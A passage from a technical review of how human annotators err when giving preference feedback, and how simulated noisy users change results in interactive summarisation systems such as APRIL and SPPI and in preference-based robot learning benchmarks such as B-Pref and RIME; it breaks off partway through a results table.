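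*TaP* (2025) reports that general annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, and gives a range of 60–75% for earlier work. By the same conversion as before, 60% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 28%, and 80% to about 11%. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged 400 pairs of replies from a dementia-care assistant and reached an alpha of 0.59, more than twice the figure for Kreutzer's translation pairs.

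Some of the variation comes from how researchers treat ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time. In the remaining 46% of cases, one person saw a difference and the other did not. A system that forces users to choose would turn many of those ties into guesses, and half of the guesses would look like errors.

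Published agreement can also be high because researchers removed annotations that disagreed. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected three to five annotations for each pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. They list this processing among the reasons for the high figure.

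Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, kept every annotation in two other datasets and got kappas of 0.27 and 0.39. The datasets differ in other respects, so filtering does not explain the whole gap. *HelpSteer2* (2024) allows a more direct comparison within one project, where kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after human review and automatic checks of the annotations. An interactive system receives its user's answers uncleaned, so a simulated user's error rate will be too low if a researcher sets it from cleaned data.

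### Errors that lean in one direction

A preference for longer answers is the easiest systematic error to measure but one of the harder ones to interpret, because longer answers are sometimes better.

In the lawyers' study, the better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker document in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer, and asked lawyers to judge again. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers' success rate would fall from 67% to about 56%. The estimate assumes that extra length helps a good document as much as brevity hurts it. The researchers also point out that careful legal work may need more words because it covers details and unusual cases.

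That defence is weaker in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer and tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria. How strongly annotators favour longer answers also varies between languages and datasets. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), they did so most often in Hindi, where they judged the longer answer more relevant in 86% of comparisons. By contrast, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined a dataset in which the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

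There is less direct evidence about tone. The French government runs a public site, described in *compar:IA* (2026), where visitors vote between chatbot answers. Its developers warn that a confident manner, emojis and even a faster response may attract votes, but they give no measurement of this. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators mentioned style in only 5.9% of the reasons they wrote down, though they had been told to concentrate on substance.

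Written reasons may be poor evidence of what caused a choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers and then explain why. On some trials, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants did not object in 91% of 200 such trials. One participant rejected an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised that same explanation as "specific and accurate", although it describes Lucifer as a planet.

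This suggests that asking users to explain or confirm their answers would catch few mistakes. It does not prove that the original choices were bad, because the page showed only one answer and people may forget the wording of a text they have just read once.

An answer's position seems to have little effect on preferences on average. In the dataset that Wang and colleagues collected, the mean preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is). This average could hide individual habits that cancel out across thousands of annotators but not within one person's session. Position may also matter more when people have little other basis for choosing, as with two nearly equal summaries. Wu recalls an old experiment in which shoppers faced four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost.

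Fatigue is a plausible source of error in long sessions. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. For two of them, runs of identical labels grew steadily longer, and the longest runs came in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply. This is thin evidence about preference judgments, since the study covered only three people and a different task. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in an annotator's state could distort preferences in a consistent direction, which would make fatigue worse than random error. At 43 seconds per choice, ten questions take about seven minutes and a hundred take about 72 minutes, so fatigue matters more for large query budgets.

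The wording of a request can also change how people judge it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied people's ratings of how harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language.

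The less consistent half of the annotators also rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. However, the scale itself could explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

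### Disagreement without a mistake

Annotators can also disagree because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues found clear disagreement about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then read samples of these pairs to work out why. In one pair, the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and either could suit a particular reader.

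Length of this kind contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Ambiguous questions contributed to about a fifth. Faults in the answers, which some annotators might miss or take less seriously, contributed to 14% in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error.

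Their method probably overstates this, because someone who reads two answers looking for a reason to disagree will usually find one, while a bored annotator's random clicks leave no evidence in the text. The list of causes also has no category for inattention. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 32% of choices changed after three days. Differences between people cannot explain those changes, because each person was compared only with their own earlier choices.

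Both explanations can be true of the same data. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a kind of disagreement that asking each annotator the same question again would miss. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each could be consistent and still disagree with the others. They also found inconsistency in a dataset called PRISM, where one annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which is hard to explain as a difference in values.

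*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM's 1,500 participants from 75 countries as evidence that preferences are subjective, and warns that a single reward model may discard acceptable alternatives. A system that adapts to each user avoids that problem, but it has to ask users directly, because other people may be poor at guessing their preferences. In a small pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), three annotators tried to predict which chatbot replies the original participants had preferred. The best annotator was right 72% of the time, and the worst was right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

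### What counts as the right answer

An annotator's error rate depends on which answers the researcher treats as correct, and for preferences there is rarely an obvious choice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) observes that preference labeling typically has no "true label", because people may legitimately differ. Researchers therefore have to use a substitute for it. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), OpenAI selected its annotators partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. By that measure, an applicant with different but sensible preferences would have looked less reliable.

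The answers that people are scored against can be unreliable too. The participants in Wu's experiment agreed with the existing labels in a well-known preference dataset only 56% of the time. Those labels came from other annotators, who had agreed with the dataset's researchers only about 63% of the time, so errors in the labels, as well as carelessness by the participants, could explain the low agreement. In the lawyers' study, a document counted as "excellent" if the model had been told to write an excellent one. A lawyer who preferred a "good" document was marked wrong even if the model had happened to do better on that attempt.

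For summaries, the stand-in is overlap with reference summaries that other people wrote. If a reader errs on a share e of pairs and the reference misrepresents what the reader wants on a share r, and the two are independent, the measured error rate is

$$e(1-r) + r(1-e)$$

The fitted curve gives an error rate of 39% at a utility gap of 1. That figure could come from a reader who errs 20% of the time if ROUGE ranked 32% of such pairs opposite to the reader's real preference, or from a reader who never errs if ROUGE did so for 39% of them. We cannot tell these cases apart from the study's answers, and Gao and colleagues themselves later blamed one odd result on a mismatch between ROUGE and users' real judgement.

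Random errors slow a learning system down, but a reader with steady, unusual tastes still gives it consistent answers to learn from. A simulated user built on the fitted curve treats the whole 39% as random error, so it may be less consistent than the person it represents. The system could then learn faster from the real reader than from the simulated one, but the summary this reader prefers could still get a lower ROUGE score.

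## Simulation experiments in interactive summarisation

With a simulated user, researchers can choose how the user makes mistakes and test the same summariser with and without them. Some of the experiments below make that comparison, while others use only a user who is never wrong.

### Marking important word pairs

P.V.S and Meyer built a summariser whose users mark important bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words. The system first gives each bigram a weight equal to the number of source articles that contain it. It then drafts a summary from the sentences whose bigrams have the highest total weight within the length limit. The user sees the draft with its bigrams highlighted and marks the important ones. The system then changes the weights and produces another draft. In the simplest version, marked bigrams get the maximum weight and unmarked ones get zero. Other versions start with drafts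 full of bigrams that the user has not yet seen, or that a classifier is unsure about.

After ten rounds of error-free marks based on the reference summary, the version with uncertainty sampling had raised its ROUGE-2 score (which counts shared bigrams) from .183 to .729 on DBS, a German collection of educational texts. No selection of sentences could have scored more than .750. On DUC'04, a set of 50 news topics from the 2004 Document Understanding Conference, the score rose from .090 to .178, and the maximum was .212.

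Gao and colleagues later criticised the system for needing up to 350 marks from a user. That figure applies only to DBS, where the summaries are about 500 words long and the simulated user made 348 marks on average. On the DUC news topics, where the summaries are 100 words long, it made between 11 and 16. Both counts exclude the bigrams that a real user would have to read and reject.

P.V.S and Meyer did not test what happens when users make mistakes, but the design of their system suggests that mistakes would be harmful. The system never asks about the same bigram twice, so no later answer can correct a wrong one. At least one version also stops exploring after the first round in which the user marks nothing, so a user who loses interest for one round would end the search early. Even without errors, sparse feedback from one simulated user on a DUC'04 topic led one version to finish with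 a worse summary than the one it started from.

### Two ways to learn from preferences

In 2018, Gao and colleagues compared two systems that learn from choices between whole summaries. One of them, SPPI (Structured Prediction from Partial Information), is an older method that they adapted from translation and other language tasks. It estimates a summary's utility as a weighted sum of its text features, w·φ(y), and works as follows:

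1. SPPI draws two summaries, favouring pairs with a large estimated utility gap. The probability of drawing a pair is proportional to exp[w·φ(yᵢ) − w·φ(yⱼ)], so a pair with an estimated gap of 3 is about 20 times as likely to come up as a pair with no gap.
2. The user picks the better summary.
3. SPPI adjusts the weights w once and discards the answer.
4. After the last question, it outputs the summary with the highest estimated utility.

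APRIL first learns what the user wants and only then writes the summary. The 2018 version works like this:

1. APRIL asks its questions, keeps every answer, and fits the weights to all of them with the Bradley–Terry model.
2. It averages the learned score with a fixed formula H, which rewards a summary for covering the source articles and penalises repetition. The combined score is α w·φ(y) + (1 − α) H(y).
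3. It ranks a pool of 10,000 candidate summaries by this score.
4. A reinforcement learner makes 5,000 practice summaries and receives a reward for each, equal to the share of candidates that the summary would beat.

Ten answers can therefore guide 5,000 practice attempts in APRIL, while in SPPI they lead to only ten small adjustments.

The number α sets how much weight APRIL gives to the score learned from the user's answers, relative to a fixed formula. Gao and colleagues set it to 0.3 for a budget of ten questions and 0.7 for a budget of 100. When they used the learned score alone, none of their ways of choosing questions beat the fixed formula with ten questions, so at small budgets APRIL's performance depends mostly on the formula.

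### Simulated users that make mistakes

Gao and colleagues ran both systems with the perfect oracle and with two types of noisy oracle. The constant noisy oracle answers at random with probability c and correctly the rest of the time. Half of its random answers happen to be right, so

$$P(\text{correct}) = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

The experiments used c = 0.1 and c = 0.3, which give error rates of 5% and 15%. The logistic noisy oracle errs more often on close pairs, following the logistic curve from the theory above. The width of this curve is m, and the experiments used m = 0.3 and m = 1.

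Comparing these widths with one fitted to real people's answers requires a conversion, because the utility scale changed between the two APRIL papers. In 2018 the best possible summary scored about 3. In 2019 the researchers multiplied the scale by 10/3, so that it ran to 10, and fitted a width of 2.14 to the answers of 12 readers. On the 2018 scale that width is 2.14 × 3/10, or about 0.64, which lies between the two widths they had tested.

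| Utility gap (0–10 scale) | Constant, c = 0.3 | Logistic, m = 0.3 | Fitted to people, m ≈ 0.64 | Logistic, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% correct | 73% | 61% | 57% |
| 3 | 85% | 95% | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 85% | 99% | 91% | 82% |

The constant oracle is much more reliable than people on close pairs and somewhat less reliable on easy ones. The two logistic oracles have roughly the right shape, and the result for people should fall between their results if the fitted curve is accurate.

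### The learned ranking

The first test measured how well APRIL's ranking of the candidates matched the true one, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On DUC'04, the fixed formula alone reached a τ of .206, meaning it ordered about 60% of all pairs correctly. After 100 questions chosen by uncertainty sampling, τ was .418 (about 71% of pairs) with the perfect oracle and .225 (about 61%) with the noisiest user.

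The table gives the gain in τ over the fixed formula after 100 questions, for three ways of choosing them.

| Simulated user | Uncertainty sampling | SPPI's sampling | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | +.212 | +.134 | +.052 |
| Constant, c = 0.1 | +.180 | +.111 | +.042 |
| Constant, c = 0.3 | +.124 | +.065 | +.006 |
| Logistic, m = 0.3 | +.118 | +.071 | +.025 |
| Logistic, m = 1 | +.019 | +.019 | +.004 |

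With uncertainty sampling, 56% of the gain achieved with a perfect oracle remains at m = 0.3, and only 9% remains at m = 1. If people answer according to the fitted curve, tests with the perfect oracle overstate this gain by a factor of about 2 to 11.

Uncertainty sampling also loses its advantage as errors increase. It leads SPPI's sampling by .078 with the perfect oracle and by .047 at m = 0.3, but with the noisiest user (m = 1) the two tie. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the pairs each method chooses. SPPI's sampling tends to pair a good summary with a bad one, which even an unreliable user can usually tell apart. Uncertainty sampling favours candidates in the middle of the utility range, which are often close in utility, so a logistic user often gets them wrong. Testing with the perfect oracle alone would have made uncertainty sampling look like the clear winner.

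The constant user with c = 0.3 and the logistic user with m = 0.3 harmed uncertainty sampling about equally, although their error rates were probably very different. The constant user is wrong 15% of the time. *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation* later used a logistic user of the same width as m = 0.3 and measured an error rate of 34%. That study chose its questions with other selection rules, so the figure may not apply exactly here. Still, the comparison fits the theoretical argument that mistakes on nearly equal pairs do less harm than mistakes spread evenly over all pairs.

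### The finished summaries

A better ranking is only useful if it leads to better summaries, so Gao and colleagues scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a summary shares with a reference summary. On DUC'04, APRIL scored .372 without any interaction. With 100 questions, it scored .415 with the perfect oracle and .391 with the noisiest user. The noisiest user therefore raised the score by .019 instead of .043, which means the errors removed 56% of the benefit of asking questions. The two final scores differ by only 6% because APRIL reached most of each score without interaction.

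The same comparison for both systems on three sets of news topics, each time with 100 questions, looks like this:

| System and dataset | No interaction | Perfect | Logistic, m = 0.3 | Logistic, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRIL, DUC'01 | .324 | +.039 | +.026 | +.023 |
| APRIL, DUC'02 | .350 | +.043 | +.030 | +.019 |
| APRIL, DUC'04 | .372 | +.043 | +.035 | +.019 |
| SPPI, DUC'01 | .323 | +.030 | −.002 | −.003 |
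| SPPI, DUC'02 | .350 | +.041 | +.002 | +.001 |
| SPPI, DUC'04 | .372 | +.020 | +.015 | +.009 |

When either logistic user gave the hundred answers, SPPI's gain over its starting point disappeared on two of the three datasets. With ten answers from these users, it did no better than its starting point on any dataset. Gao and colleagues explain that SPPI has no way to balance the user's answers against prior knowledge, whereas APRIL does this with a fixed formula.

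APRIL had the higher ROUGE-1 score with every simulated user, at both budgets and on all three datasets. A researcher who tested only with the perfect oracle would therefore have picked the right system but misjudged the margin. On DUC'02 the two systems were practically tied after 100 perfect answers, at .393 and .391. At m = 0.3 the scores were .380 and .352, an advantage for APRIL, its main one, that was not visible with the perfect oracle. On DUC'04 the errors instead reduced APRIL's lead, from .023 to .010 at m = 1.

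The perfect oracle was most misleading about how many questions a user needs to answer. On DUC'01 and DUC'02, ten perfect answers produced better summaries than a hundred answers from any of the four noisy users. On DUC'04, this held for all but the least noisy user, who was wrong 5% of the time. Noise therefore reduced the value of the answers much more than the theory predicts. If 15% of answers are wrong at random, the factor 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, is about 2, so a hundred such answers should be worth about 49 correct ones.

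The setting of α may partly explain this. It rises from 0.3 to 0.7 as the budget grows from ten to 100, however unreliable the answers are, so the system gives the user's answers the most weight when it has collected the most mistakes. A lower α might have preserved some of the gain, and Gao and colleagues say that more systematic work on this setting could improve their results.

The accuracy of the ranking across all candidates is also an unreliable guide to the quality of the final summary, which depends mainly on whether the top of the ranking is right. On DUC'04, a hundred answers with 15% errors gave a better overall ranking than ten perfect answers (.330 against .253) but a slightly worse summary (.404 against .410).

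Factors other than errors also limit performance. When Gao and colleagues skipped the questions and gave the reinforcement learner the true utilities as rewards, it scored .484 on DUC'04. A hundred perfect answers achieved only 38% of the improvement possible with the true utilities. The remaining gap depended on the number of questions, the simple model of utility and how the system chose its pairs.

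### The 2018 human evaluation

Gao and colleagues also asked seven readers to compare summaries from APRIL and SPPI on three topics. All seven preferred APRIL's summary on every topic. The paper's abstract cites these "real-user experiments" alongside the simulations as evidence that APRIL advances the state of the art.

However, both systems had learned from ten answers by the perfect oracle, and the readers saw only the resulting summaries, so the experiment does not show whether APRIL can learn from people who make mistakes. It does show that people agreed with ROUGE about which summaries were better, which is useful because the simulated user's preferences came from ROUGE.

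The choice of oracle probably also favoured APRIL. With ten questions on DUC'04, its ROUGE-1 lead over SPPI was .032 with the perfect oracle and .015 with the noisiest user. The leads on DUC'02 were similar, at .033 and .014, while on DUC'01 the lead hardly changed. Readers might still have preferred APRIL's summaries after noisy feedback, but perhaps not unanimously. Gao and colleagues called a larger study with an interactive interface the logical next step, and a year later they ran a small trial in which people answered the questions themselves.

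### A simulated user fitted to people

For the simulations in their 2019 article, Gao and colleagues used only the logistic user with the fitted width of 2.14. They also added a second version of APRIL, in which a neural network replaces the linear model that guides the reinforcement learner. The linear version uses a method called temporal difference (TD) learning, as in 2018. These are the ROUGE-1 scores on DUC'04:

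| Questions | SPPI | APRIL, linear (TD) | APRIL, neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .372 | .372 | .373 |
| 10 | .373 | .384 | .388 |
| 50 | .376 | .388 | .396 |
| 100 | .381 | .391 | .407 |

After ten questions, the linear version scored .384. The 2018 system had scored .410 with ten answers from the perfect oracle. Both started from .372, so the gain shrank from .038 to .012, or by about two thirds.

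It would be wrong to blame the whole difference on human error, because Gao and colleagues changed several other things in between:

- The system now chose summaries that differed as much as possible from the previous one, instead of the most uncertain ones.
- Each question introduced one new summary instead of two.
- The weight on the learned score was 0.5 for every budget, where it had been 0.3 for ten questions and 0.7 for 100.
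- The reinforcement learner made 3,000 practice attempts instead of 5,000.

The 2018 results allow a rough estimate of how much the errors contributed. In that experiment, ten answers gave .398 at m = 0.3 and .388 at m = 1, and a user with the fitted width should score between these. Errors alone would therefore have lowered the score from .410 by .012 to .022. The actual drop was .026, so errors probably account for between about half and most of it, and the other changes for the rest.

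Shorter training is one plausible cause of the remainder. The 2018 paper reports that cutting the practice attempts from 5,000 to 3,000 made the summaries significantly worse. With the true utilities as rewards, the linear learner also scored lower on DUC'04 in 2019 (.473) than in 2018 (.484).

SPPI's 2019 scores on DUC'04 after ten and 100 questions match the 2018 scores for the noisiest user to the third decimal place, on all four versions of ROUGE. Two simulations with different error rules would be unlikely to agree so closely. The 2019 article may have reused the older figures. If so, its SPPI results on this dataset are for a less reliable user than the one it describes. This does not affect the comparison between APRIL's results in the two years.

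Errors in one part of a system can hide the value of an improvement elsewhere. With the true utilities as rewards, the neural version of the summariser beat the linear version by .019 on DUC'04. With the fitted user, the lead was .004 after ten answers and .016 after 100. Gao and colleagues found no significant advantage on any dataset with ten answers, which they attribute to the poor quality of the score learned from so few.

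Simulating a realistic user also affected how the researchers chose their questions. Of the 56 settings they compared on DUC'01, the best relied mostly on the rule that favours dissimilar summaries, and that rule alone did almost as well. They suggest that it works because dissimilar summaries tend to differ more in quality, so the user makes fewer mistakes, and because they come from different parts of the candidate pool, so the system learns about more of the pool from each answer. Only the second reason would apply with a perfect oracle, since it makes no mistakes.

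### A learner designed for noisy answers

In *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation*, Simpson, Gao and Gurevych kept the noisy user but replaced the learner with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates each candidate's utility and how uncertain that estimate is. The model starts from an automatic quality score, so the score influences the questions from the beginning. APRIL's 2018 version added such a score only after the user had answered all the questions.

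Their most successful rule compares the current best summary with the candidate that has the greatest expected improvement over it. If the candidate's estimated utility minus that of the current best is d, and the uncertainty (standard deviation) of this difference is s, the expected improvement is

$$\text{Imp} = s\left[z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)\right], \qquad z = \frac{d}{s}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. Suppose a candidate seems to be one point worse than the current best. If s is 0.5, the expected improvement is only 0.004, so asking about this candidate is almost pointless. If s is 2, it is 0.40, because the candidate could well turn out to be better.

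The table compares the final summaries with those from the earlier learner, which uses the Bradley–Terry model and uncertainty sampling. All scores are ROUGE-1.

| Dataset | No interaction | Earlier learner, 20 questions | New learner, 20 questions | Earlier learner, 100 questions | New learner, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUC'01 | .324 | .335 | .355 | .337 | .370 |
| DUC'02 | .345 | .364 | .385 | .366 | .406 |
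| DUC'04 | .375 | .390 | .419 | .377 | .422 |

With 20 questions, the new learner gained two to three times as much as the earlier one. On DUC'04, its gain of .044 was about the same as APRIL's gain from 100 perfect answers in 2018. The two systems started from different quality scores, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that better methods can make up for a lot of human error. The runs with 100 questions also used a richer description of each summary, so the extra answers alone do not explain the difference between the two budgets.

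The simulated user was more reliable than the fitted curve suggests people are. It had a width of 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, less than half the fitted width of 2.14, and was right 66% of the time. Simpson and his co-authors say this corresponds to the accuracy of the annotators in the 2019 study. But those annotators compared pairs that the researchers had picked to have particular utility gaps, whereas the simulated user compared randomly assembled summaries, which are often close in quality. An accuracy of 66% at a width of 1 implies a typical gap of about 0.7. At that gap, a user with the fitted width would be right only about 58% of the time, and the system would need roughly four times as many answers to get the same information.

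A separate experiment supports concentrating on good candidates. The researchers gave the reinforcement learner the true utilities for DUC'01, then replaced the rewards of the worst summaries with a single low value. Performance improved until about 90% of the candidates shared that value. Mistakes in ranking bad summaries should therefore do little harm, while mistakes near the top matter much more. The new learner handled the close comparisons near the top at a width of 1, and it would be useful to know whether it still does at 2.14.

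Badly chosen questions could make the system perform worse than if it had asked none. In one test, the system started from SUPERT, an automatic quality score based on a language model, and asked 20 questions. The researchers measured the quality of the 100 candidates it then ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. On DUC'01, the earlier learner scored .550 with uncertainty sampling and .633 with random questions, compared with .602 for SUPERT alone. The order was the same on the other two datasets.

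Wrong answers may not be the main reason for this. In a parallel experiment, the system had to find the best of 100 answers to a question on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and the simulated user was right 83% of the time. On cooking questions, the expected-improvement rule raised the share of correctly chosen answers from 48% to 75% with ten comparisons, while a rule that seeks the most information lowered it to 37%. The researchers think errors are unlikely to explain the drop. They suggest that rules that seek out uncertainty start by comparing many poor candidates, and that the winner of each such comparison can rise above better answers the system has not yet asked about. They did not test a simulated user who was always right, so the experiment cannot directly separate the two effects.

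All of the simulated mistakes were random, but Simpson and his co-authors acknowledge that real users may make systematic errors. They add that they expect users in their intended applications to depart from any standard answer, because those users are adapting the system to their own needs. This reasoning holds where the departure reflects taste, but not where it comes from a habit such as picking the longer summary out of tiredness.

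### Later summarisers

Later work has not consistently adopted realistic noise. In *SumRecom*, a system posted in 2024, users choose which of two concepts matters more to them. The simulated users base their answers on the reference summaries, and the description of the experiments does not mention errors. Summary quality rises steadily as the budget grows from 10 to 35 questions, which would be expected if every answer were right.

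The paper also reports higher ROUGE scores than APRIL and SPPI, but the scores it lists for those two systems are almost identical to those Gao and colleagues had published for them before any interaction. On DUC'04, for example, it lists .373 for APRIL and .382 for its own system, but the neural version of APRIL had already reached .388 after ten answers from the fitted user. The paper therefore seems to compare a system given error-free feedback with two systems given none, which provides little evidence about which of them learns best from a person.

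*Make The Most of Prior Data* (2022) simulates its user as a constant noisy oracle with c = 0.1, which errs far less often than the readers in the measurements above. The researchers justify the noise because people can misjudge two candidates of similar quality, but their error rule ignores similarity. This matters because the user always compares two summaries of the same document by the same model, which may often be close in quality. On a set of Reddit posts, the system improved noticeably within 64 questions, scoring 28.6 on ROUGE-1 (out of 100) compared with 26.0 for a simpler version. Without a run at a higher error rate, it is hard to know how much of that improvement would remain with real people.

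Another approach is to let users report their doubts. In *Adaptive Summaries* (2020), users can accept or reject a concept, say how important it is, and indicate how confident they are. A system could then give less weight to low-confidence answers. Testing this properly requires a simulated user who is sometimes unsure and whose confidence is somewhat correlated with accuracy.

*Hone as You Read* (2021) provides the strongest evidence from summarisation that noise can change which method performs best. It compared several ways of adapting a summary to a reader's interests, using simulated feedback at different noise levels. The most complex method, which optimises how well the summary covers those interests, performed best when the feedback had little noise but fell behind as the noise increased. Noise did not hurt the simple heuristics and may even have helped them. The differences were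 small, with less than 5 points out of 100 separating the control from a method with privileged information about the reader. Still, a researcher who tested only with clean feedback would have chosen the complex method, although a simple heuristic would have worked better with noisier readers.

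## Simulation experiments in control, translation and classification

Most of the noisy simulations in summarisation come from a few researchers and allow at most 100 questions. Experiments in other fields are larger and vary the simulated user's mistakes in more ways. Some of the most thorough come from robot control, where an agent (a program that controls a simulated robot) learns from comparisons between short clips of its own behaviour.

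The annotator watches two clips of the agent and picks the one that looks more like the desired behaviour, such as good walking. A reward model learns from these choices, and the agent trains to earn a high predicted reward. The next questions use clips of its new behaviour. Researchers therefore do not have to write a formula for good walking.

### Six simulated teachers

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for testing how such agents cope with imperfect answers. Researchers had evaluated the main earlier methods with a perfect oracle, which Lee and colleagues considered unrealistic. The benchmark has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Each task already has a formula for the true reward at every moment, so a clip's total reward can serve as its utility.

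The simulated users, which the benchmark calls teachers, all follow the same procedure:

1. If both clips earn less than a "skip" threshold, the teacher discards the question.
2. If the two totals differ by less than an "equal" threshold, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference from a Bradley–Terry model.
4. With probability ε, it reverses that preference.

The model in the third step is

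$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta (R_i - R_j)}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

Here r_t is the true reward at step t of clip i, and H is the length of the clip, 25 or 50 steps. The constant β sets how reliable the teacher is and equals 1/w, where w is the width of the logistic curve in earlier sections. If γ is below 1, rewards near the end of the clip count for more. Each of the six teachers changes at most one setting:

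| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, no thresholds | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs more often on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses 10% of answers, whatever the gap |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Discards pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | Equal threshold above 0 | Declares a tie between similar clips |
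| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |

Stoc is a logistic noisy oracle, and Mistake is a constant noisy oracle with c = 0.2. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which uses the same two error rules, points out that Mistake corrupts easy comparisons as often as hard ones and so produces answers that no reward function can explain. The Myopic teacher is quite extreme, since the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry just over half of the weight.

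Rewards have a different scale in each task, so Lee and colleagues set both thresholds to a tenth of the current agent's average reward per clip. But they left β at 1 in every task. The error rate of Stoc therefore depends on the size of a task's rewards, which makes Stoc's results hard to compare across tasks.

### When a tie is worth more than a right answer

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods with these teachers. The better one, PEBBLE, first lets the agent explore without feedback so the earliest clips are varied, and rescores all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both methods learned fairly well from Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the two teachers that give wrong answers.

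They published these results as graphs. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later ran PEBBLE with five of the teachers and reported the scores as numbers. The walking tasks, Walker and Quadruped, have a maximum score of 1,000, and the arm tasks are scored by success rate. Each number is an average of five runs.

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
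| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistake (10% errors) | 749 | 292 | 93% | 37% |

Reversing one answer in ten cut the Quadruped score by more than half but made little difference to the button task. Equal and Skip did better than the perfect oracle on three of the four tasks. The scores vary a lot between runs (the standard deviation for Oracle on Quadruped is 194), so five runs could produce this difference by chance, but Lee and colleagues had already seen the same pattern on Quadruped in ten runs of their own.

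A teacher that declines to choose can be more useful than one that always chooses correctly, probably because a tie provides information about the size of the gap. Suppose two clips differ in utility by only 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator would prefer the better one 52% of the time, but the perfect oracle picks it every time. The reward model's loss is −ln P, where P is the probability it assigned to the teacher's answer. For a correct pick, the loss is 0.64 at an estimated gap of 0.1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, so training pushes the estimate well above the true gap. After a tie, the loss is lowest at an estimated gap of zero, which is close to the true value of 0.1.

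Skipping probably also helps because it discards only pairs in which both clips are poor, so the reward model can use its limited capacity to tell good behaviours apart. Simpson and his co-authors similarly found that the ranking of the worst 90% of candidate summaries hardly mattered.

A perfect oracle is therefore an upper bound only for questions that make the user choose one of two options. If people can answer "about the same" or "neither", a simulation with forced choices may understate what the system could learn from a careful user. Equal and Skip are also idealised, because they apply their thresholds to the true reward and never report a tie by mistake.

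The ties also affect how active learning performs. On Quadruped, choosing questions by uncertainty worked best. When the Equal teacher answered, these uncertainty-based methods received more ties than the others and still produced the best agents. A tie from an error-free teacher is informative, whereas Stoc would have answered the same close pairs almost at random.

### Filtering out the wrong answers

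RIME is a version of PEBBLE that tries to recognise wrong answers and remove them. It relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. An answer that still surprises the reward model after some training is therefore more likely to be wrong. The method works like this:

1. While the agent explores, RIME trains the reward model to predict the reward for exploring, so that the model does not start from random values. Cheng and colleagues call this a warm start.
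2. Once answers arrive, RIME calculates how surprising each one is, as −ln P.
3. It trusts answers whose surprise is below a threshold. The threshold includes an extra allowance early on, when the model is still unreliable.
4. It reverses any answer to which the model gave a probability below 1 in 1,000.
5. It ignores the answers in between and trains the reward model on the rest.

On Walker, the threshold settled at 0.97, so the final filter ignored any answer that the model had given a probability below 38%. On the button task, the probability cut-off was 49%, so RIME ended up accepting almost only the answers its own model would have predicted.

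Cheng and colleagues used the Mistake teacher and raised its error rate while keeping the number of questions fixed:

| Task and number of questions | Method | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
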